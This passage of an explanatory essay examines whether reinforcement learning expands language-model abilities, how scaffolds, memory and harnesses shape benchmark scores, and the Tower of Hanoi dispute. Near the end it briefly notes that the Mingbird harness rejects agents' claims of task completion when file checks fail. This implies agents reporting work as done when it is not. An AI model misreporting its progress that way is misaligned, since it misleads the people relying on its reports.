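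Another experiment used a Qwen model specialised in mathematics and 29 GSM8K problems that the starting model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but that the trained model got right. Given 64 attempts at each, the starting model solved all 29. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the starting model already solved these problems in 23.5 percent of single attempts, and within eight attempts 78 percent of the time. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for solving these 29 problems, but it can't show whether training adds anything on problems that the starting model solves once in a thousand attempts.

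### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues tested fairly short training runs, and some researchers think longer ones would give different results. Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. Du and colleagues also found a hint of this. When they trained their model for another 2,000 steps, its accuracy ignoring format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. Their published percentages fit a test of 120 problems, which would make the improvement 13 problems. But in the run by Yue and colleagues, more training steadily reduced pass@256. Longer training alone is evidently not enough, and the choice of problems and algorithm probably matters.

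The usual reinforcement learning algorithms learn nothing from a problem when every attempt at it fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to get around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They give the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how soon it succeeds. A teacher model then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained can solve in 256 attempts. The researchers fine-tune the model on these solutions, then apply ordinary reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. They run the whole cycle three times.

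The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts at each. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these within the same number of attempts, but failed on 38 problems they had previously solved.

These results don't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a stronger model's solutions can help a weaker model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Cai and colleagues report no test of a model that got the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so their results don't show what reinforcement learning contributed. Some of their starting models also scored suspiciously low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15.2 percent of MATH500 on the first attempt, against 49.8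 percent for an older Qwen chat model of about the same size. A reasoning model shouldn't be that far behind, so a length limit or the answer format may have lowered its score, and part of its later improvement may have come from overcoming that problem.

The effect of plain RLVR varied widely with the starting model. It raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, a larger gain than the curriculum produced, but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500 from 73.6 to 55.4 percent. The average change of −0.5 points includes both a large gain and a large loss, and a general rule about RLVR's effect on pass@k would have to account for both.

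### Small improvements that multiply

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, accept that RLVR strengthens skills a model already has, but argue that this can produce new abilities. If a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each right independently with probability 0.3, it solves the whole problem with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024.$$

If training raises the accuracy of each step to 0.7, the probability of getting all five steps right rises to $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. The model could already do each step some of the time, but it now solves the whole problem about once in six attempts instead of almost never.

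To make claims like this testable, Wang and colleagues define capability by thresholds. A problem is out of reach if the model's success rate is below about 2.3 percent. They infer this from 128 attempts without a success, since $3/n$ is a rough upper limit for the true rate of an event that doesn't happen in $n$ trials. A problem is feasible if the success rate is at least 12.5 percent, or an average of at least one correct answer in eight attempts. Problems in between are transitional.

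They tested the idea on four invented systems of calculation that the models had probably not seen before. In one, a state consists of three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping from Z back to A. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained the models only on single operations, for 100 steps of reinforcement learning, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that had been out of reach, 22.6 percent became feasible, and the trained models solved these in about 60 percent of attempts. A model's success rate on long problems closely followed the product of its accuracies on the separate steps.

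Almost all the starting models were chat models, so this is another comparison between two stages of post-training. The average reward was close to zero when training began and then rose sharply. Given what Du and colleagues found, some of that early rise may have come from learning to put the answer in the required box. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single operations they had been good at.

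### Agents that search in several steps

A model that uses tools might gain more from reinforcement learning, because what it finds in one step determines what it can do in the next. To answer a question about the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. If it can search only once in each attempt, more attempts don't help much. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most $T$ rounds of tool use.

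One study gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a tool for searching ten short texts per question. The researchers trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning on 200 questions and another by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same questions. The test had 100 questions that needed chained searches, 100 that needed two independent searches, and 100 mathematics problems without a tool. Each model had 64 attempts at every question.

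On the chained questions, with up to five searches, the starting model solved 77 at least once, the fine-tuned copy 73 and the reinforcement-learning copy 81. The reinforcement-learning copy solved 5 questions that the starting model never solved, and failed on 1 that the starting model did solve. It did slightly worse than the starting model on the first attempt, at 33.5 percent against 36.3, and moved ahead only at around four attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what agents can do when a task requires several dependent steps.

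The evidence for this is thin. If training had made no difference, each of the six questions on which the models differed would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would then occur with probability

$$2 \times \frac{6+1}{2^6} \approx 0.22,$$

so it is quite compatible with chance. The questions with independent searches also split 5 to 1. Pooling both kinds gives 10 to 2, with a probability of about 0.04, which is some evidence that training helped with searching, but not that chained searches are special. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is clearer. There the chained questions split 9 to 1 in favour of reinforcement learning, with a probability of about 0.02.

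The paper gives confidence intervals instead of a test like this. The team simulated 64 new attempts at each question, using each model's observed success rates, and got overlapping 95 percent intervals of 2 to 8 for the questions gained and 1 to 5 for those lost. The simulation also can't detect the most important error here. If the starting model failed a question in all 64 attempts, its observed success rate is zero, so it fails every simulated attempt too, even if its true rate is 1 percent.

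All the results also come from one training run. A version of the model from 150 steps before the end of that run solved 78 of the chained questions, only one more than the starting model.

On the questions with independent searches, raising the search limit from two to five lowered the starting model's first-attempt accuracy from 31.6 percent to 18.6 percent. Each figure is based on thousands of attempts, so the drop isn't chance. Perhaps the agent kept searching when it should have answered. Zhai and colleagues prove that PASS@(k,T) can't fall when $T$ rises, because an agent can leave the extra rounds unused. Their proof assumes that a higher limit doesn't change how the agent behaves, and here it apparently did. If each model gets whichever limit suits it best, the reinforcement-learning copy's lead on these questions shrinks from four to two.

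In this study, "base" means a chat model that Qwen had already post-trained, so the results can't show whether the original base model already knew, or could have learned, how to chain searches. The tests on mathematics problems also don't repeat the experiment by Yue and colleagues, because the agent's reinforcement learning included no mathematics.

Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as a shift towards strategies that the starting model already used, with little increase in the range of strategies. On the five newly solved questions, the starting model typically found the right first text but failed to use it to make a good second search. This fits both the view of Wang and colleagues that a model can solve new problems by doing familiar steps more reliably and the view that training brought out an existing ability. The two sides could therefore agree on everything that happened and still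 describe it differently.

### Why unlimited attempts can't settle the question

Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems for which PASS@(k,T) stays above zero as $k$ grows without limit. Reinforcement learning expands capability, by their definition, if it adds a problem to this set. But a language model normally gives every token some probability. If the least likely token in a correct answer of $L$ tokens has probability $\varepsilon > 0$, the model writes the whole answer with probability at least $\varepsilon^L$, and

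$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \left[1 - (1-\varepsilon^L)^k\right] = 1.$$

Every model's boundary therefore already includes every problem with a correct answer short enough to write, so training cannot expand it. This is true even of UNIFORM, which picks its tokens at random.

Some samplers exclude unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 95 percent. Under that setting, a correct answer can have a probability of exactly zero, so there is a boundary on what the model can solve even with unlimited attempts. This boundary depends on the sampler as much as on the model, because changing the 95 percent to 99 moves it while the weights stay the same.

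Yue and colleagues recognise that random sampling would eventually find any answer. They reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which people can afford. That is a reasonable defence, but it turns the boundary into a question of budget, and the five studies draw it in different places:

| Study | Attempts per problem | When a problem counts as within reach |
|---|---|---|
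| Yue and colleagues | 128 to 1,024 in the main tests | At least one success |
| Du and colleagues | 64 | At least one success |
| Wang and colleagues | 128 | A success rate of at least 12.5 percent |
| Zhai and colleagues | 64, with up to five searches each | At least one success (in theory, with unlimited attempts) |
| Cai and colleagues | 256 | At least one success |

These criteria give different results for the five-step problem, even with the same weights and success rates. With a success rate of 0.24 percent, the base model has a 27 percent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 1,024. After training raises the rate to 17 percent, Wang and colleagues would say that the model had gained an ability. With 1,024 attempts, Yue and colleagues would probably have found that the base model already had it.

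People who say that RLVR only brings out existing abilities therefore have to specify a number of attempts and show that the base model's successes within that number aren't lucky guesses. Even then, "only" may be misleading. In the five-step example, training cuts the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success from 285 to 4. The effect is larger for longer tasks. At 70 percent accuracy per step, a task of 50 independent steps would take nearly 40 million attempts for an even chance, but at 99 percent accuracy a single attempt succeeds 61 percent of the time. Nobody would make 40 million attempts, so for practical purposes the trained model can do something that the base model couldn't.

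If the starting model fails 64 or 128 times on a problem, that doesn't show that RLVR created a new ability, because a model with a 1 percent success rate could easily fail that many times in a row. A better test would give the starting model many more attempts at the problems that only the trained model solved. In the study of search agents, a thousand extra attempts at each of the five newly solved questions would have meant 5,000 more runs, and the team had already made 32,000 for each model on the chained questions alone. If the starting model still never succeeded, the evidence for a new ability would be much stronger, although it would cover only roughly a thousand attempts per question with that prompt and that tool.

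The right number of attempts to allow when measuring a model depends on whether the user can check its answers. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can use one correct program in a thousand. Somebody who asks a medical question and can't check the answer gets no use from an ability that shows up once in a thousand attempts, so pass@1 is the relevant figure for them.

### Results at frontier scale

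None of these studies compares a leading company's model with its own base model. Yue and colleagues tested the largest models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 32 billion parameters. Du and colleagues worked with 1.5 billion, and the other three teams with at most 12 billion. The training runs were also small. The search agent was trained on 200 questions in about 55 hours on a single graphics processor, and training on the invented calculation systems took only 100 steps.

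Yue and colleagues leave open whether RLVR on a larger scale could eventually overtake the base model, and they suggest that training with many rounds of interaction might produce new ways of reasoning. Small improvements at each step compound over a long task, which gives some reason to expect the biggest differences there. Long tasks are also the hardest to test with pass@k, because each attempt can take hours and a thousand attempts would be very expensive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have both the base and post-trained weights for their leading models and could run the comparison.

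## When memory, tools and surrounding code count as part of the system

An agent that looks up a film director's nationality may answer with a fact that is not stored in its weights. Whether the agent knew the fact depends on whether the texts it searched are part of the agent. Philosophers ask the same question about people who rely on notebooks. Computer scientists ask a related question about how much more a fixed network can compute when it has somewhere to write.

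### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers published "The Extended Mind" in 1998. In their best-known example, two people want to visit a museum. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has a very poor memory and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Their argument goes roughly like this:

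1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook guides what he does in the same way as Inga's stored memory guides her.
3. Information is a belief because of the role it plays in somebody's thought and action, wherever it is stored.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

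An opponent can reject the second premise by finding an important difference between the notebook and a memory. Trott considers reliability as a possible difference, since a notebook can be lost or wrong, but replies that memories in the brain fail too. To reject the third premise, an opponent would have to explain why it matters whether the information is inside or outside the skull.

A more common objection is that if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then his phone, the internet and the colleague he asks for directions may be too. Philosophers call this cognitive bloat. Clark and Chalmers partly answered it with conditions that the notebook meets: Otto always has it with him, can easily get at the information, and trusts what he reads without checking. He also put the information there because he once accepted it, though they were less sure this condition was necessary. Most of the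 internet fails at least one of these conditions. Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think the argument goes wrong earlier, because something can constantly affect a mind without being part of it.

Trott avoids the bloat by asking what belongs to a particular cognitive system during a particular operation, rather than what belongs to somebody's mind. He takes this approach from distributed cognition, a theory Edwin Hutchins developed by studying how crews navigate ships. Near a coast, some sailors take bearings on landmarks, another writes the bearings down, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The lines cross at the ship's position, which no single sailor worked out. Hutchins therefore studied the crew, the instruments and the chart together, which doesn't require the crew to share a consciousness.

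### Four additions to a language model

Trott suggests that when a model uses a search engine, the system includes the model, the calls it makes and at least the web pages it opens for the task, but not the rest of the internet. The table applies this test and the conditions from Otto's case to four additions.

| | Always at hand? | Trusted without a check? | Did the model write it? | Part of this operation? |
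|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad for intermediate steps | Yes, until the text gets too long | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Search engine | Only if the scaffold provides it | Sometimes | No | The pages it returns |
| Python interpreter | Only if the scaffold provides it | Usually | The code, but not the result | Yes |
| Person who picks the best output | Only while the person is there | Yes, if the choice is final | No | Yes |

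The scratchpad is the closest match to Otto's notebook. It arguably meets the conditions better than the notebook does, because the sampling loop feeds the whole text back for every new token, whereas Otto has to decide to look. The interpreter is harder to judge because the conditions are about stored beliefs, and it calculates but stores little. Under Harding and Sharadin's fixed point rule, the interpreter would belong to the model only if every test included it.

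A person who picks the best output is hard to classify. Suppose a model writes sixteen proofs, fifteen of them wrong, and a mathematician finds the correct one. In Hutchins's account of distributed cognition, she is part of the system that produced the proof, so the success is joint. Few people would report it as something an LLM can do, but many would if a program had found the correct proof instead, even though the program would have done the same job. Distributed cognition describes both systems well, but we can't use it to decide which of them the word "LLM" should cover.

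Trott also describes a scheme by Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues that sorts the parts of such systems by the kind of human memory they resemble. A searchable store of documents is like semantic memory, which holds facts, and written intermediate steps are like working memory. Procedural memory, or knowing how to do things, includes both the model's weights and the code engineers wrote around it, so the scheme puts the network and much of its scaffold in the same category.

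### A program that calls a model

Otto is obviously the thinker whose mind might extend into the notebook, but with a language model and its scaffold, it is less obvious which part is the thinker and which is the accessory. One argument in online discussions is that "scaffolded LLM" is as odd a name as "scaffolded system call" would be for an ordinary computer program. Programs make many system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file, but people describe a program by what it does as a whole. On this view, a scaffolded model is also a program, and some of its subroutines are calls to a model.

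One reply in similar discussions is that eyes are scaffolding too. They are attached to the brain and help with many kinds of thinking, and most people would do their jobs worse without them, but people don't credit the eyes with the work. The same is true of a text editor, which a programmer uses for almost everything. A scaffold can therefore be large without being specialised for one task, and a capable agent might build its own.

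Each description fits some systems. When a fixed program breaks a task into tiny questions and has a small model answer each one, the program provides most of the structure, and another model could answer the questions instead. But when a model receives an open-ended request and writes whatever code it needs, the interpreter is more like something the model uses, as a person uses their eyes or a text editor.

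### What one pass and a chain of thought can compute

Complexity theory provides some general arguments about the limits of what training can make a network do. They treat a transformer as a circuit, a set of simple gates arranged in layers. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input. In these circuits, a gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such circuits can compute anything that a fixed-depth transformer can compute in one pass. So no choice of weights will make a fixed-depth transformer solve a problem outside TC⁰ in one pass at every input length.

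This limits only how a network copes with ever longer inputs. For any fixed length there are finitely many inputs, so a big enough network could store all the answers. A problem in TC⁰ can still be hard for a trained model. Multiplication of whole numbers is in TC⁰, for example, so the theorem doesn't explain why a transformer might fail to write a 20-digit product straight away.

How much computation a chain of thought adds depends on how fast the chain can grow. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, prove that a chain whose length is only proportional to the logarithm of the input length $n$ doesn't take the model out of TC⁰. With two symbols and $3\log_2 n$ steps, for example, there are only

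$$2^{3\log_2 n} = n^3$$

possible chains, so a circuit can check them all side by side. Longer chains do help. In a 2024 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a chain that grows in proportion to the input lets a somewhat idealised transformer solve problems that are probably beyond a single pass. If the chain can be any polynomial length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

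"Can" here means that suitable weights exist. Someone could in principle set them by hand, but the proof gives no reason to expect that pretraining or reinforcement learning will find them.

### What external memory and search add

A chain of thought still has to fit into the model's input. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans removed this limit by connecting Flan-U-PaLM, an already trained Google model with 540 billion parameters, to an external memory that a simple program read and wrote. He showed that the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, without any change to the model's weights. But the machine he chose has only 15 states and two symbols, so the model only had to respond correctly to a small, fixed set of prompts, which he could check one by one. A table of about thirty rules could have replaced the model. The unlimited memory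 was outside the network, and Schuurmans had written the prompts that made up the program.

Gai and colleagues prove a sharper result about the gap between a model and its scaffold. Their problem is like working out whether a traveller can get from one airport to another using only one-way flights. The model answers only whether there is a direct flight from $u$ to $v$, by looking up an entry in a table. The scaffold keeps a list of the airports it has reached and queries the model about flights from each one. With $N$ airports, it needs at most $N^2$ queries and memory proportional to $N$. No fixed-depth transformer can solve the same problem if it has to answer from the whole table with a chain of thought of at most logarithmic length. The proof assumes that the complexity class NL is not contained in TC⁰, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

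In this theorem, the scaffold is the program and the model is its subroutine. A single line of code could do the lookup instead, and the search would work just as well. The theorem shows that a simple component can be part of a powerful system, just as a transistor can.

The team tested whether a model can learn to work without its scaffold. They trained tiny transformers on nested brackets and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and added a search program. Then they trained a second model of the same size to write out the whole search itself. It performed worse than the scaffolded model however they varied the training data, but large enough models matched it. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6 percent with a scaffold of 85 calls and about 36 percent when trained to reproduce the scaffold's work in one answer. A 4-billion-parameter model closed that gap.

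Gai and colleagues think their theorem explains this pattern, but it covers chains of logarithmic length, whereas the models they trained wrote out search records that grow with the problem. With a chain that long, a transformer may well be able to represent the search. In some experiments, the scaffold also had a verifier to score each step, while the trained model had to predict those scores itself, which could account for part of the gap.

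Another experiment shows that a model with external memory can still do much less in practice than in theory. *To Infinity and Beyond*, a 2025 paper on state space models, an alternative to the transformer, trained small models to use a memory tool. On some tasks, the models then solved much larger problems than they had trained on. They did this less well on the Tower of Hanoi, where the length of the answer grows exponentially with the number of disks.

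### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and $n$ disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to get the whole stack to the third peg. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the other $n-1$ disks out of the way, and afterwards must move them back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

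$$T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1.$$

The shortest solution takes 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Each move is easy to find. The number of the disk to move is one more than the number of zeros at the end of the move's number in binary. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, which ends in two zeros, so move 12 moves disk 3. None of the theorems above prevents a transformer from writing the list of moves.

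In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on this puzzle, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and had to give every move in a single answer without tools. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made hardly any difference.

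Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, blamed the failures on the length of the answers. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve disks but not thirteen. Some outputs stopped with a remark that the pattern continues. But Lawsen acknowledges that most of the models collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40, too early for the answer to have run out of space.

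Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. So the models could write the algorithm, which is in many programming textbooks. This doesn't contradict the Apple result, because an interpreter, rather than the model, would make the 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that allowing tools would reveal nothing about step-by-step execution, and compare it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. The comparison is fair if the claim is about the network alone. But their conclusion about "fundamental barriers" to reasoning is broader, and writing a correct general solution requires at least part of that reasoning.

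Lawsen was right that another of the Apple puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The Apple team dropped those cases and pointed out that models already failed with three pairs. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

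### One move at a time

Answer length does not fully explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures on the Tower of Hanoi. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked the model for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, it still failed from around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks, usually because they moved disks back and forth without making an illegal move.

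Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate model call for every move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The scaffold discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept calling the model until one answer led every other by three votes. With GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, the system solved the 20-disk puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

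The voting is what makes this possible. If a call is right with probability $p$ and the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, their simplified model gives the chance of getting all $s$ moves right as

$$\left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right]^{-s}.$$

With one error in a thousand calls, the chance is practically zero for $k=1$, about 35 percent for $k=2$ and 99.9 percent for $k=3$. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely independent, and one move needed 18 rounds.

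They also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. The Apple results look different, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which implies an error rate well below 1 percent per move, yet its failures with eight disks came after about 40 moves. o3-mini collapsed in the Apple tests but was very accurate one move at a time, so the difficulty seems to lie in working through a long solution within one answer. *LEAD* (2026) could locate the errors more exactly because it makes models write the position after every move, which separates a bad choice of move from a mistake about where the disks are.

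The four main tests bear on different claims:

| Test | What the model wrote | Help it got | Result | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | All moves in one answer | None, or the algorithm | Collapse from 7–8 disks | The network can carry out a long procedure in one answer |
| Lawsen | A program | An interpreter for the moves | Very high accuracy with 15 disks | The network can state the procedure |
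| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | A few moves per request | The current position | Failure from about 8 disks | Answer length alone explains the collapse |
| Meyerson and colleagues | One move per call | The strategy, filtering and voting | 20 disks without an error | A system built on a model can carry out a very long procedure |

Newer models still show the collapse, at least up to early 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small versions of the puzzles but fell sharply on larger ones, often by more than 50 percent. The developers of these models have all released newer ones since, so today's limits may be higher.

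Utsho and colleagues interpret a sudden fall in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this interpretation. If a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$, it solves a puzzle with $n$ disks with probability $p^{2^n-1}$. At 99.5 percent accuracy per move, the model would solve the puzzle 86 percent of the time with five disks, 28 percent with eight and 0.6 percent with ten. A person who understood the method perfectly but slipped on average once in 200 moves would show the same sudden fall.

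## How much of a score comes from the scaffold, and how scores are reported

GPT-4.1-mini solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi because a scaffold gave it one move at a time and put each move to a vote. The benchmark scores that companies advertise also depend on scaffolds, sometimes as much as on the model. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same new model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

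### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number human players took, so a model loses points for wasted actions even if it finishes the game.

Both scores come from the same model weights. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same interface. During a game, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. These preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and replace older material with a summary when the conversation gets too long (compaction).

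Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had objected to the official harness, after the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth as many output tokens.

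The two headline figures for Astra also differ in how much the model reasoned. The 62.7 percent is for the "max" setting and the 99.9 percent for "high":

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

At the same effort setting, the gap is 35.9 points for "max" and 45.1 for "high". Changing the effort moves the Standard score by up to 45 points but the adapter score by only about 3, so the effect of extra reasoning depends almost entirely on the harness. In the bottom row, where effort is "none", the score rises from 35.2 to 96.7 percent with the adapter. This is odd because, if "none" really switches private reasoning off, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve. Most of the gain would then have to come from how the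 adapter handles a long history.

ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter measures how well a model does with features its developer designed. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels and does not claim that Astra is AGI. OpenAI recommends relying on evaluations that use its product settings, because its models learn to work with retained reasoning and customers use them that way.

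OpenAI has a good point about the comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, and a harness that erases a model's reasoning removes something the human testers had. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because with the adapter every setting scores so close to 100 percent that the test barely distinguishes between them. Neither score measures the weights alone, since the notes in the Standard harness are also external memory.

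People can easily drop the harness label when they repeat a score. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. OpenAI's launch page quotes an ARC Prize representative on "human parity", but the quotation doesn't name a harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison uses Astra's score on the Standard harness, which was 62.7 percent.

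The harness's share of the 92-point gap between Sol's 7.8 and Astra's 99.9 can depend on whether the model or the harness is changed first. Changing the model first raises the score from 7.8 to 62.7, and changing the harness then adds 37.2 points. But if the adapter would have added 25 points to Sol's score, as OpenAI's settings did on the public games, then changing the harness first would add only those 25 points, and changing the model would add the other 67.

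### Splitting a score into parts

Statisticians have a standard way to avoid choosing an order, which is to test every model in every scaffold and work with averages. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$ as

$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average over all harnesses minus $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is the harness's average over all models minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is what remains of the pair's average after subtracting $\mu$ and both effects, so it is positive when a model and a harness work unusually well together. The last term is noise, the difference between one run's score and the pair's average over repeated runs.

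An invented example shows what this split can and can't do. Two models each take a test in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 55 |

Model A leads by 20 points in scaffold X, and model B leads by 20 in scaffold Y. The score of 70 splits into

$$70 = 55 + 0 + 5 + 10,$$

with nothing for the model, 5 points for the scaffold and 10 for the interaction. To see how much each part matters across the table, we square its values and add them up. The model part comes to 0, the scaffold part to $4 \times 5^2 = 100$ and the interaction to $4 \times 10^2 = 400$. By this measure, the choice of model explains none of the variation, although anyone who has already chosen a scaffold can gain or lose 20 points by choosing the wrong model.

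Now suppose the tester adds a third scaffold that gives exactly the same results as X. Model A's average rises to 60 and model B's falls to 53.3, so A's model effect becomes +3.3 points even though neither model has changed. The "model part" of a score is an average over the scaffolds the tester chose to include, and when rankings reverse between scaffolds, that choice can determine which model has the higher average.

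### The shares in a controlled study

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. The tasks range from calculating risk scores to resolving insurance denials in a web browser. They hosted every model on their own machines with the same settings, so only the harness differed within a comparison. On average across four groups of tasks, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variance in scores, the harness for 12 percent, the interaction between model and harness for 12 percent, and noise for 18 percent.

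These are shares of the differences between scores, so they don't mean that 58 of every 100 points come from the model. They also vary with the task. When the agent had to find a fact in a long patient history, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for 40 percent of the variance. On complex data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, noise accounted for 40 percent and the model for only 36 percent.

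The result also depends on which models are included, as in the invented table. Across all five models, changing the model affected scores on patient histories more than changing the harness did, but the reverse was true across only the three models in the paper's main results.

On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent gave an answer. On questions that every harness had answered, a model's scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 between harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by up to 0.54. With one model, the ZeroClaw harness ran out of time in 50 of 96 calculation runs, while other harnesses usually produced a gradable answer. A low score in that case is weak evidence about whether the model can do the calculation.

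Small models seem to depend on the harness even more. Wang and Huang (2026) report that a model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 in their own harness, *Mingbird*, and 0.271 in the best of three others. In the other harnesses, 53 of the model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although the time limit was at least an hour and a half. Mingbird checks the working files and rejects a claim of completion if the checks fail. When the team switched off five of its six end-of-task interventions, scores on new tasks fell by 0.152. Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the main test, which is a reason for caution about the size of the lead. This is less of a concern for the experiment with the checks, because it compares Mingbird with itself.

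The scaffold can also change the scores of larger models. Wang and Huang cite a comparison by Jason Starace, who ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The same model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds. Starace registered his plan before running the comparison, so he couldn't choose the most striking analysis afterwards.

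### Rankings that reverse

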